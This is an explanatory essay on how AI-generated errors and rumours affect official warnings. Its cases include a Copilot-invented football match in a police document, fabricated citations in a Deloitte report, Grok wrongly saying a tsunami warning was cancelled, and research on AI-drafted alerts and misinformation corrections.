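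Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, an interim letter to the home secretary, that the silver commander wrote the document, apparently with approval from the most senior level of the force. The bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it, and some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit. The person who ran the search knew that Copilot had supplied the match, but the people who later answered for the document in public say they did not, so at some point the match seems to have been passed on without its source.

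Several outsiders had a chance to question the evidence. The UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body, reviewed the force's intelligence and decisions in a report dated 21 October, and Guildford told MPs that the unit supported both. The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job is to hold the force to account, raised no concerns about the evidence when he wrote to MPs on 20 November. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs concluded that the advisory group also failed to challenge the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam that made up much of the police case were on public record.

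After somebody leaked the document, *The Sunday Times* reported on 23 November that Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. On 1 December Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that the West Ham match had not happened. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said that Maccabi's last match in Britain was at Chelsea, with 3,000 Maccabi fans present, and that he had been there. The hearing was 87 days after the Copilot search and 25 days after Aston Villa had played Maccabi without away supporters.

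### Two denials and a correction

At the same hearing, the MP Paul Kohler suggested to Guildford that the force had done an AI search and put the result straight into the document. "Not at all," Guildford replied. He had been told that the mistake came from "social media scraping".

Guildford gave a different explanation on 6 January 2026. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said he had a note on the subject and the force had "got to the bottom of" it. He said an officer had looked in the national police database on football, found nothing, and googled the answer. "We do not use AI," he said. When the committee's chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford said he understood it was just a Google search. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, sitting beside him, also said nobody had used AI.

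Three days later Guildford learned about Copilot. He wrote to the committee on 12 January with a "profound apology", which The JC quoted, and said his earlier belief had been "honestly held". A member of the force had separately told Cooke's inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. But its members understood that people inside the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, and they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. Harris (2026) reported in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that he lost his job over the affair. A conduct investigation followed, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026) was still writing to MPs about it in late August.

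The public learned that the match was false 38 days after the advisory group's meeting, and learned why another six weeks later. The denials were official statements about how the force had produced an earlier official statement, and MPs had no way to test them. They could only notice that the explanation had changed from social media to Google. The truth came out because an inspector was able to interview people further down the chain of command.

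The Copilot search was also unauthorised. The force was still considering whether to let staff use AI, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, Westminster Brief's copy of a parliamentary debate. The JC reported that an ethics panel had questioned the idea only weeks earlier. Staff who use a tool without permission have a reason to keep quiet about it, which may explain how a chief constable could sincerely assure Parliament that his force did not use AI. A rule against AI can make such assurances less reliable if nobody checks whether staff follow it.

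### How much the invented match weighed

The invented match probably had very little to do with the original ban. The sentence Cooke quotes from the document includes an opponent, a competition and a date, but no allegation of disorder. Senior officers heard about the match on 17 September and kept planning to host the visitors.

Their plans changed after 1 October, when a chief inspector spoke online to three Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Maccabi fans had committed some of the violence around that match and been the target of much of it. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, called the conversation the "tipping point". The force had also received high-confidence intelligence, on the day of the Copilot search, that some local people planned to "arm themselves" before the upcoming match. It expected large protests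 and wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder when Legia Warsaw's supporters came to Villa Park in 2023.

Cooke's team watched recordings of the police briefings to the advisory group on 7 and 16 October and found that the match was not among the evidence the group heard before it advised the ban. Eight days later, the match appeared in the written case for keeping the ban. But Cooke adds that the errors in the document would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

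Guildford told MPs that the match "had no material impact" on the document. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but on this narrow point he seems to have been right. The trouble is that the match was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the same document. These are some of the others:

| Claim in the police document | What Cooke's inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch police said 1,200 |
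| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one reported assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| 500–600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted some individuals, but there was no significant disorder in the areas where most Muslims live |

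People made some of these errors without software. Guildford described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption" by the silver commander about how many officers several days of policing would require. The figure of 500 to 600 fans may have come from bad addition. Lord Mann told MPs that 50 to 70 fans were involved in a confrontation with taxi drivers, while about 400 others were in a casino as a group waited outside to ambush them. He thought somebody had added the two numbers together. If so, the police counted several hundred potential victims as attackers.

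AI contributed more than the invented match, though. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated from a Copilot query. The gold commander at the time included some AI-derived information in a letter to the advisory group on 10 October, six days before the ban. Because the evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot tell exactly which claims came from the software or how much they influenced anyone. So although the invented match hardly mattered, we cannot conclude the same about AI as a whole.

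Cooke mainly blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and found no sign of antisemitism or malign intent. The pattern of errors supports him. Apart from the match, the seven inaccuracies he listed all made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than the evidence did. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going against the fans would be 1/2⁷, or less than 1%. That figure is rough, because the mistakes were not independent and Cooke listed only some of them, but carelessness alone doesn't explain the pattern very well.

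The search is harder to blame on bias. Roberts told MPs that the national football database held nothing on Maccabi's matches in Britain because the club had played there without recorded incidents. Kohler replied that this *was* the answer. If police file reports whenever there is trouble, an empty record is decent evidence of quiet visits, but somebody treated it as a gap to fill. O'Hara objected that the search took place at the start of planning, when the force still expected to host the fans, so nobody could have run it to justify a ban. The dates support him. Bias better explains why, over the next seven weeks, nobody carefully checked anything in the file that made Maccabi's supporters sound dangerous.

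### A wind map and a list of references

In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias struck the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. Bittle (2026) reported in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that an emergency manager in an Alabama county published an inaccurate graphic that the manager had made with a chatbot. It showed where the storm might bring the coast a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind that meteorologists mostly associate with storms outside the tropics.

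The same person made and published this graphic. A meteorologist in Alabama spotted the problem and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. Myers said the manager had wanted people to focus on the risk to his county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". The call came in the same month as the storm, so the error lasted weeks at most and possibly only hours. It was much quicker to find than the West Ham match because professional forecasters were tracking the same hurricane with their own data.

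An exaggerated warning can also put people at risk. A map that marks one stretch of coast as dangerous implies that the rest is less so, and people living just outside the marked area may take this to mean they are safe.

Invented references are a less noticeable problem. In 2025 the Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a professor at his university with a book he had never heard of. He found citations to other works that did not exist, and the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. He alerted the press. The Associated Press reported that the department published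 a corrected version in early October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and the firm agreed to refund part of its fee.

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but references let readers check the findings without taking the consultants' word for them. A false reference makes a claim look provable when it isn't. Most readers never check footnotes, and the officials who accepted the report evidently did not check all of these. Rudge needed no special access to catch the error, but he had to know the field well enough to notice that one title sounded wrong.

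### The case for letting machines draft warnings

People write bad warnings too. Bittle reports that most emergency managers are not very good at alerting the public quickly. They use jargon that outsiders may not understand and leave out information. During a flood, a county official may have to write to a hundred thousand people between phone calls, with little practice. A program that turns "saturated ground conditions" into an instruction to keep away from a named hillside could save lives.

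Most US emergency agencies do not permit employees to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think state and local staff are probably using it widely anyway. If they are right, many agencies can realistically choose only between supervised and unsupervised use.

*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on quality. The researchers took descriptions of nearly 18,000 real emergencies from an archive of US public alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, broke each description into a sequence of events and wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for each event. The researchers gave it official US advice on how to behave in each type of crisis, plus rules on tone from earlier research with a panel of 17 specialists. Two experts in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the warnings. They found wrong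 advice in five and made small edits to 38 more, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

The error rate of 0.5% is based on only five cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Even at 0.5%, about 520 of the roughly 104,000 warnings in the collection would tell people to do the wrong thing. Unlike bad advice from a neighbour, a wrong instruction in a tornado alert reaches everybody in the area at once.

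The expert review did not compare the model's warnings with ones that agency staff wrote under pressure, which is the comparison an agency would most want. Human error rates may well be higher. The reviewers judged the wording and the advice, and the model worked from a description of each emergency that somebody had already written, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when the description is wrong. The police in Birmingham and the emergency manager in Alabama had a different problem, because they took the facts themselves from the software.

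Gonella and colleagues trained another model, Llama 3.1, to write warnings. Supplying the official advice with the request proved essential for types of emergency that were missing from its training. This matters because an agency is most likely to want help with a disaster it has never faced before.

Elise Karinshak and colleagues compared AI-written messages with official ones in *Working With AI to Persuade* (2023), although the messages were about vaccination, not emergencies. Participants rated a selection of messages by GPT-3, an early language model, as more effective than messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When the researchers varied the source labels in a further experiment, people still preferred the AI-written text, but they thought less of messages that carried an AI label. The researchers had picked out the better GPT-3 messages beforehand, so the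 result supports machine drafting with a human editor more than machine drafting alone.

These were ratings, and people who rate a message highly may still stay at home during a flood. If the pattern carries over to behaviour, disclosing the use of AI need not cancel the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jargon-filled alert gets 50% of residents to leave, a clearer AI draft gets 60%, and a label saying that AI helped to write it lowers that to 56%. The labelled draft would still get more people to leave than the original, and the agency would not have to explain later why it hadn't disclosed its use of AI.

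### Checks that would have caught the errors

A list of European fixtures would have shown anyone at West Midlands Police that the West Ham match never took place. So would a call to London's Metropolitan Police, which would have policed it. Kohler asked Guildford why nobody had made that call, and Guildford said he believed it was because the information was irrelevant. That is a poor reason for leaving a claim unchecked in a document that will support a ban, because readers cannot tell which sentences the writer considers irrelevant.

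The claims about Amsterdam needed a different check, since the events behind them were mostly real and the police had inflated or reversed them. The force had official Dutch reports that contradicted several claims, including the one about the river, so a colleague could have compared the two line by line. The force could also have sent the draft to the Dutch commanders and asked whether they recognised it. The committee's chair asked Guildford whether anyone had gone back to Amsterdam about the figure of 5,000, and nobody had. The chief inspector's handwritten notes of the Dutch conversation would have helped, but he turned them into an email eight days after the conversation and then disposed of them. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

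Recording the origin of each claim in a few words would have taken even less effort. If the claim about the West Ham match had kept the label "Copilot, not checked", the silver commander would have had a reason to check it. Even if he hadn't checked it, Guildford could have given MPs the right answer on 1 December.

The Alabama manager could have shown his graphic to a meteorologist before publishing it, or compared it with the official forecast for the same coast. Checking the Deloitte report required looking up its references. At three minutes each, a hundred references take five hours, which is little time for a contract worth A$440,000. Looking up a title catches an invented book but not a real one that the writer has misrepresented, so the checker also has to read the cited passages for the claims the argument depends on.

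Emergency staff often have less than five minutes to check a warning. They can do most of the checking in advance by approving fixed instructions for each type of disaster and letting software fit them to the event. The person on duty then only has to compare the hazard, place and time with the incident log. Giving that comparison to a second model would be risky. Gonella and colleagues found that a language model agreed with people's judgments about pairs of warnings 83% of the time, but those judgments concerned tone and advice. The model had no way to check whether the road in the message was under water.

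## What do people do when they cannot check?

In November 2026 a rumour spread through the United States that the electricity would fail on the 17th and stay off for 90 days. No household could inspect the national grid, and nobody could check the prediction before its date. People had the rumour, a series of official denials, and their own observation that an unusual number of things had stopped working.

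### The blackout that was due on a Tuesday

Much of what the rumour drew on was true. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced FORTRESS, a programme to make large military bases more self-sufficient. On 25 October Fox News Digital reported that the Pentagon might require bases to manage on their own for at least 90 days. The British government had just launched Be Ready, a campaign encouraging households to keep three days of supplies. Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post on Truth Social Urging People to 'Stock Up'* (2026) gives both plans as background to the rumour.

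*National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) lists a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November, a nationwide halt to flights on the 13th, trouble at several major banks on the 16th, and faults at Apple and on the National Security Agency's internal network on the 17th. The Federal Aviation Administration blamed the flight halt on a contractor upgrading a router in Arkansas. The 17th was also the date of a national test of the Emergency Alert System, which interrupts television and radio. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Federal Communications Commission had announced the test in September, and federal rules require one at least every three years.

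Two forgeries linked these facts. On 14 November a TikTok account posted a video in which Trump seemed to announce a 90-day blackout before the end of the year. Briceño (2026), in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, found the original footage, from a 9 November news conference where he said nothing of the kind. The account was using the clip to promote buying cryptocurrency before the blackout. Also on 14 November, an X account posted what looked like a Truth Social message from Trump urging Americans to store at least 90 days of food and water and withdraw their cash from the bank. Lead Stories searched his account, and an independent archive of his posts in case he had deleted the message, and did not find it in either.

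FEMA replied on Facebook, joking that it enjoyed "a good fan theory" and assuring people that "there is no secret emergency happening here". The test went ahead on the 17th without a power outage.

### Buying without believing

Some people did stock up. Walmart, Costco and Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden stores, all reported higher sales of emergency goods, according to The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026). Costco's comparable US sales, excluding petrol, rose 8.1% in October, and the investment firm Mizuho Securities estimated growth of 11% to 12% in the last week of the month, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions*. If the month's four weeks were about equal in size, growth in the first three averaged about 7%, four or five percentage points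 lower than in the last. Early holiday shopping may account for some of the difference.

The buying began in late October, well before the Microsoft failure and the flight stoppage. Nik Modi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, traced it to the Pentagon plan, which people on social media had misread as a sign of a coming blackout. That fits the dates better than the explanation from Mizuho's analyst, who attributed the buying partly to the two outages in a note quoted in CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages*. The outages may well have kept the buying going, though.

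Other figures are more dramatic but less informative. On 15 November, 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website were sold out, but Costco may not have stocked many $7,000 generators. Mint's *Doomsday fears, blackout rumours and tech outages* cites an Axios report that sales at Survival Frog, an online survival shop, rose 450% in the three weeks after 27 October, mostly because of new customers. Nobody can estimate how many households that represents without knowing the shop's usual sales. Modi called the stockpiling a "modest tailwind" for a few kinds of food.

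News coverage gave sales figures but no figures for cash withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's weekly count of currency in circulation would reveal a national run on the banks, but not a small one. If a million households each withdrew $1,000, the total would be $1 billion, less than 0.05% of the more than $2 trillion in circulation.

Sales figures are also a poor measure of belief. On Ready.gov, the government advises keeping at least three days of water and food, so some buyers were doing what officials recommend. Suppose that storing extra rice and water costs a family $20 in money and trouble, and that going without in a long blackout would be as bad as losing $10,000. Buying then makes sense if the chance of a blackout is above 0.2%, so a shopper can sensibly buy water while thinking the rumour is almost certainly false. Even a shopper who is sure it is false has a reason to buy if others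 are about to empty the shelves.

That last reason makes the fake post's advice about cash more dangerous than its advice about rice. A run on bottled water ends when shops restock, but a bank keeps only part of its deposits as cash, so enough frightened customers can bring down a sound one. In December 2011, Latvians queued at Swedbank's cash machines because of a false rumour that the bank was about to collapse. Even people who thought the rumour improbable could have joined the queue.

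### How many people believed it?

Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, warned against treating viral posts as evidence that public belief has shifted. "Your average conspiracy theory dies on the vine," he told Watford. A view count includes people who scrolled past or laughed, and people whose feeds showed them the video because others had stopped to watch it.

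A poll taken that week seems to contradict him, but its published result concerns the outages, not the blackout, and a person can suspect hackers without expecting three months of darkness. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* covers this 2026 survey of 1,050 likely voters, of whom 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence, and 26% were unsure. Suspicion on this scale may also be normal. After Facebook and its sister services went down for at least six hours in October 2021, CivicScience found that 43% of US adults thought the outage was suspicious and only 11% thought it was a coincidence, though the two polls' questions differ too much for a precise comparison.

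Besides attack and coincidence, a third possibility is that some of the outages had a common cause but no attacker. The Straits Times described a growing view that some happened because organisations were rushing to update their software as AI tools found security holes in it at a record pace. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the incidents were "completely unrelated one from another". If the view in the Straits Times is correct, his denial may have been slightly too broad, and people who sensed a connection may have been partly right.

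### What a denial can and cannot do

People who suspect a cover-up expect the government to deny a secret emergency whether or not there is one, so a denial gives them no more information than an all-clear from an agency that calls every dam safe. Some also treat silence as confirmation, which is inconsistent with giving denials no weight. Someone who puts the chance of an emergency at 10%, and would raise it if the government stayed silent, must lower it at least a little on hearing a denial. If both responses would raise it, 10% was too low to start with.

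Officials' denials were hard to use as evidence. Asked on Fox News about stockpiling, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that he wasn't doing it and added, "Don't worry unless you see me worry." His behavior would be decent evidence, but viewers couldn't check it. Vance told the same network that the government saw no crisis coming, but that "you have to be prepared for everything". FEMA's joke about fan theories probably amused only people who weren't worried. Korrie Roth, an IT specialist and mother of five in Indiana, was not reassured by Trump's suggestion that all was well. She complained that the government was treating worried people as if they were ridiculous, according to Adevărul's *Un val de întreruperi ale serviciilor*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. She bought a hand-cranked radio and more water.

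The details of the test were better evidence of its purpose than FEMA's word. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the test would not reach mobile phones, and that the agencies had set 3 December as a fallback date in case of severe weather or a real emergency. A government that secretly wanted to prepare people for a blackout would surely have used their phones, and it would not have planned to postpone the exercise if an emergency arrived. Notice of the test was also public in September, before any of the outages. An anxious person could have checked these facts in a few minutes without having to decide whether FEMA was honest, though a determined believer could still explain them away.

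### Rumour as improvised news

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani studied rumours among Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In *Improvised News* (1966), he argued that people create rumours as they try to make sense of an unclear situation by "pooling their intellectual resources". One person has heard something, another knows how such things usually go, and together they arrive at an account they can act on. Rumour flourishes when people want more news than official channels and the press supply.

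Earlier psychologists had treated rumour more as a copying error. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had volunteers describe a picture to one another in a chain, and found that details were lost along the way. They also proposed a formula, R ~ i × a, in which the amount of rumour varies with the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the terms are multiplied, the formula predicts no rumour if nobody cares about the subject or if the evidence is completely clear.

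Both terms were high in mid-November, because flights and bank accounts matter to almost everyone and the explanations came out piecemeal from separate companies and agencies. Black Enterprise's *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages* (2026) reports that Whitney Phillips, who studies the politics of information at the University of Oregon, said this kind of uncertainty leads people to draw connections between unrelated events. Senator Rick Scott of Florida wrote that Americans felt they weren't getting the whole story, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told reporters that if it was all a coincidence, it was the biggest in history.

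Shibutani's account fits forgeries less well. It assumes that most people in the conversation want to find out what is going on, and that somebody who knows better will correct a bad guess. But whoever doctored the Trump video wanted to sell cryptocurrency, and a ranked feed does not show the better guess to the people who saw the worse one. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* describes a case from the 2023 wildfires on Maui, in which an Instagram user posted an old photo of a refinery flare as evidence of an attack and apologised a few days later. By then a larger account had used her post in a video, which got 432,000 views, more than 40 times as many as the apology.

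### Looking for a second source

People who receive a real warning rarely act on it at once. When a flood reached Denver on 16 June 1965, about 3,700 families had to leave their homes. In *Social Processes in Disaster*, the sociologist Thomas Drabek (1969) used interviews with 278 of those families to work out what they did between hearing the warning and leaving. Many did not believe it at first. Some rang the police or another authority, some asked relatives and neighbours, and some went to look at the river. Others received a second warning without seeking one, and that convinced them.

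Researchers call this delay *milling*. It takes time, but it is also a simple form of verification and can save people from a mistake. Grist cites a Department of Homeland Security study of a 2017 flood in California, when an inaccurate map on Twitter caused an unnecessary mass evacuation.

People can check independently by going to look at the river, but not by asking a neighbour who follows the same accounts. In November 2026 people asked strangers who made survival videos, and some asked Grok, the chatbot built into X. In WAMC's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026), Krystal Christensen, who makes such videos for more than 400,000 followers and subscribers, said that perhaps ten times as many people were sending her questions. She advised them not to panic-buy. But even a sensible survival-video creator has no more access to the grid than her audience.

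A false alarm in Hawaii provides an unusually clear record of milling under pressure. On the morning of 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Bhavini Murthy and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, sorted tweets from those 38 minutes and the 38 that followed. Many people spent the first period trying to find out whether the alert was real, and in the second they denounced the authorities, said they no longer trusted them, and complained that they had not known what to do.

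### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Meteorologists have the best data on whether people ignore warnings after a false alarm, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are followed by no tornado. Anger on Twitter about a false alarm does not show that people will ignore the next warning.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the country and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter, and residents thought the warnings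 were more accurate than they were. But people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to report taking shelter.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Deaths are a firmer measure than survey answers, but regions with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statisticians could not fully control for, such as housing or the kind of tornado. It is also unclear how the local false-alarm rate could change people's behaviour if they don't know it, except through habits they are unaware of. Yet Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that among 804 respondents, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though their impression of the false-alarm rate was unrelated to the real one. We think the effect is probably modest, but an agency that withheld a doubtful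 tornado warning to protect its reputation would be putting people at risk to avoid a loss of trust that might not happen.

All of these are official false alarms that came from honest forecasting. Tornado statistics therefore cannot show whether a fake video of a president makes people slower to believe a real president.

### Calling real evidence fake

People who want to escape the truth also benefit when others cannot check. This benefit, called the liar's dividend, was for some years a prediction with little data behind it. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults.

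In one experiment, participants learned about a real political scandal from a written report or a video. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician said there was so much fake material about that nobody could know what to believe. In another, the politician rallied supporters by blaming opponents for making the story up. Both versions raised support for the politician compared with no response, among people of different party loyalties. Falsely calling the story misinformation also worked better than apologising.

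But this held for written reports, and the same claims were largely ineffective against video. They also did not lower people's trust in the media generally, which is reassuring because the gloomier predictions were that the lie would damage every news source at once.

The gain from calling a written report fake is larger than the evidence justifies. An innocent politician would call a false story fake, but most guilty politicians would also call a true one fake. Suppose innocent politicians always do this and guilty ones do it 80% of the time. A reader who thought a politician was 80% likely to be guilty should then lower that only to 76% after hearing the denial.

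The video result may not last. The paper went online in early 2024, before convincing video generators were in ordinary use, and participants had good reason to think that video was harder to fake than text. Fewer people may think so after a year in which the president's account posted invented explosions. The experiments measured participants' opinions of politicians just after they had read about them. They did not cover an agency's denials about a danger to the public, or people's opinions weeks later, when more evidence has come in.

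### Too trusting or too suspicious?

If a study measures only how many people believe false stories, a person who disbelieves everything gets a perfect score. Studies that also test true stories can separate *discernment*, the gap between the ratings people give to true and false stories, from *bias*, a general lean towards belief or disbelief.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so on average their errors leaned towards distrust. The false items mostly came from stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, which may be easier to spot than a new forgery of a president.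 Even so, the finding is evidence against the idea that the public will believe anything.

Deepfakes seem to cause doubt more often than false belief. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake video in which Barack Obama insults Trump. Afterward, about one in six thought Obama had said it, and about a third were unsure. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media.

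Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2022) argue in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* that doubt can also do harm, and that how much depends on how common falsehoods are. Suppose someone sees 100 messages about emergencies, of which 95 are true, and believes 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A frightening talk about deepfakes then lowers those figures to 70% and 20%. On average, the person now believes 0.5 fewer false messages and 9.5 fewer true ones. If one of those true messages was an order to evacuate, the talk did harm. The balance changes on a channel that carries mostly fakes, where it is right to distrust everything.

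Warnings about misinformation can make people doubt true information as well as false. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people less inclined to believe true ones. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning Americans about deepfakes did not help them pick out the fakes and made them more likely to call real videos fake. An agency that tells people only to "be careful what you believe" may therefore make them more likely to ignore its next warning.

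### What authorities can do about a rumour

The usual official response is a correction. The US government now often sets up fact-checking and myth-busting pages after disasters, and FEMA's post about the alert test is similar. Corrections cost very little and often work on people who read them. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effect remained more than two weeks later.

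Those corrections came from journalists, and many covered familiar subjects. In *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks*, John Carey and colleagues (2020) found that corrections worked less well in Brazil. Corrections about Zika, then a new disease there, did not reduce the false beliefs they targeted, and they weakened some accurate beliefs about the disease. Corrections about yellow fever, which Brazilians had known for generations, worked better. Neither changed what people intended to do to protect themselves. A mysterious string of outages is closer to the Zika case because it, too, would be unfamiliar.

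Corrections also have to reach people, and a worried TikTok user is unlikely to visit a FEMA page. Sales data cannot show whether the November denials worked, because nobody knows how much people would have bought without them. Bloomberg's reporters thought the denials did little to calm the fears.

Officials can instead warn about a falsehood before it spreads, which researchers call *prebunking*. Rumours about alert tests are easy to predict. Before the October 2023 test, which did include phones, people online claimed that the signal would activate something in vaccinated people's bodies. FEMA could have added a few lines to its September notice for 2026 saying that rumours of a hidden emergency usually accompany these tests and listing the facts that contradict them. This would have cost almost nothing, and the warning would have been specific enough not to make people doubt everything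 else.

The best-known trial of prebunking taught general lessons instead. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, ran short YouTube advertisements explaining tricks such as emotional language and false choices. When asked a single question within a day of watching, viewers were about 5% better at recognising a trick. Each view cost as little as five cents. But recognising emotional language in a test question is very different from leaving $1,000 in the bank during a rumour. A genuine evacuation order may also use emotional language.

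Advance warnings also require trust. On 3 February 2022 the US State Department said that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked for evidence. The spokesman, Ned Price, replied in effect that his statement was the declassified evidence. Russia invaded three weeks later, so the broader warning was right, but no video matching the description is known to have appeared. The disclosure may have stopped the video, or Russia may never have finished planning it.

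The most forceful response is to punish people who make fakes. During floods in China in the summer of 2026, fake videos of power cuts set off panic buying in some areas. After hundreds of snakes really did escape from a breeding farm near Hengzhou, fake pictures of crocodiles appeared too. Police fined some of the people responsible and detained others for prosecution, according to Capital's *AI inventează inundații, victime și pene de curent*, a Romanian report. Huang Zhihua, a police official in Zhejiang province, said that many of them wanted followers. Such people are probably easier to deter than those who believe what they post, but Capital gives no figures on whether the fakes became rarer.

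When people can be punished for a warning that officials call false, those with early and uncertain knowledge of a danger have a strong reason to keep it to themselves. Others can then no longer take silence as evidence of safety, and officials lose a source of information. On 1 January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about an outbreak of pneumonia. Two days later they made Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about patients with a SARS-like illness, sign a reprimand for making false statements. He died of Covid-19 in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March.

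American law protects most false statements, so US authorities could not copy this approach, but they can punish narrower offences. In 2015 the broadcaster iHeartMedia agreed to pay $1 million after one of its radio shows played the emergency alert tones when there was no emergency. The rule against this protects the signal without requiring an official to decide which rumours are true. Fraud law might similarly apply to someone who doctors a president's speech to sell cryptocurrency, but not to a frightened viewer who shares it.

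## Can people ask a chatbot whether an official statement is true?

An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Russia's Pacific coast on 29 July 2025, Hawaii time, and authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 pm. That evening Grok told people who asked on X that the federal Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm "after data showed no significant waves". The centre had not cancelled it, and no waves had reached the islands by then. Four minutes after posting this false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and the warning was active. The centre did not downgrade the warning to an advisory until after 10:30 pm, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*.

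People also complained about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that often appear above its search results. One critic added "+ai" to a search to bring up a summary and called the text "dangerously wrong". The evidence against Google is weaker than that against Grok because The Star doesn't quote the summary. A Google spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly and now showed a dedicated alert.

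The danger passed without major damage, but people following the event on social media that night were getting false information that either exaggerated or understated the threat. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes how AI-generated videos of enormous waves spread within minutes of the alerts, while Grok was falsely telling people that the alerts were over.

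Grok did much better with the November 2026 blackout rumour. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026), it answered that nobody had planned a blackout and that the only scheduled event was a one-minute alert test on radio and television. The official notice of the test had been online, unchanged, since 16 September, whereas the tsunami warning was 40 minutes old when Grok claimed it had ended.

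In November Grok was only repeating the agencies' own notice, so its answer should not reassure someone who thinks the agencies are lying.

### How a chatbot gets a live warning wrong

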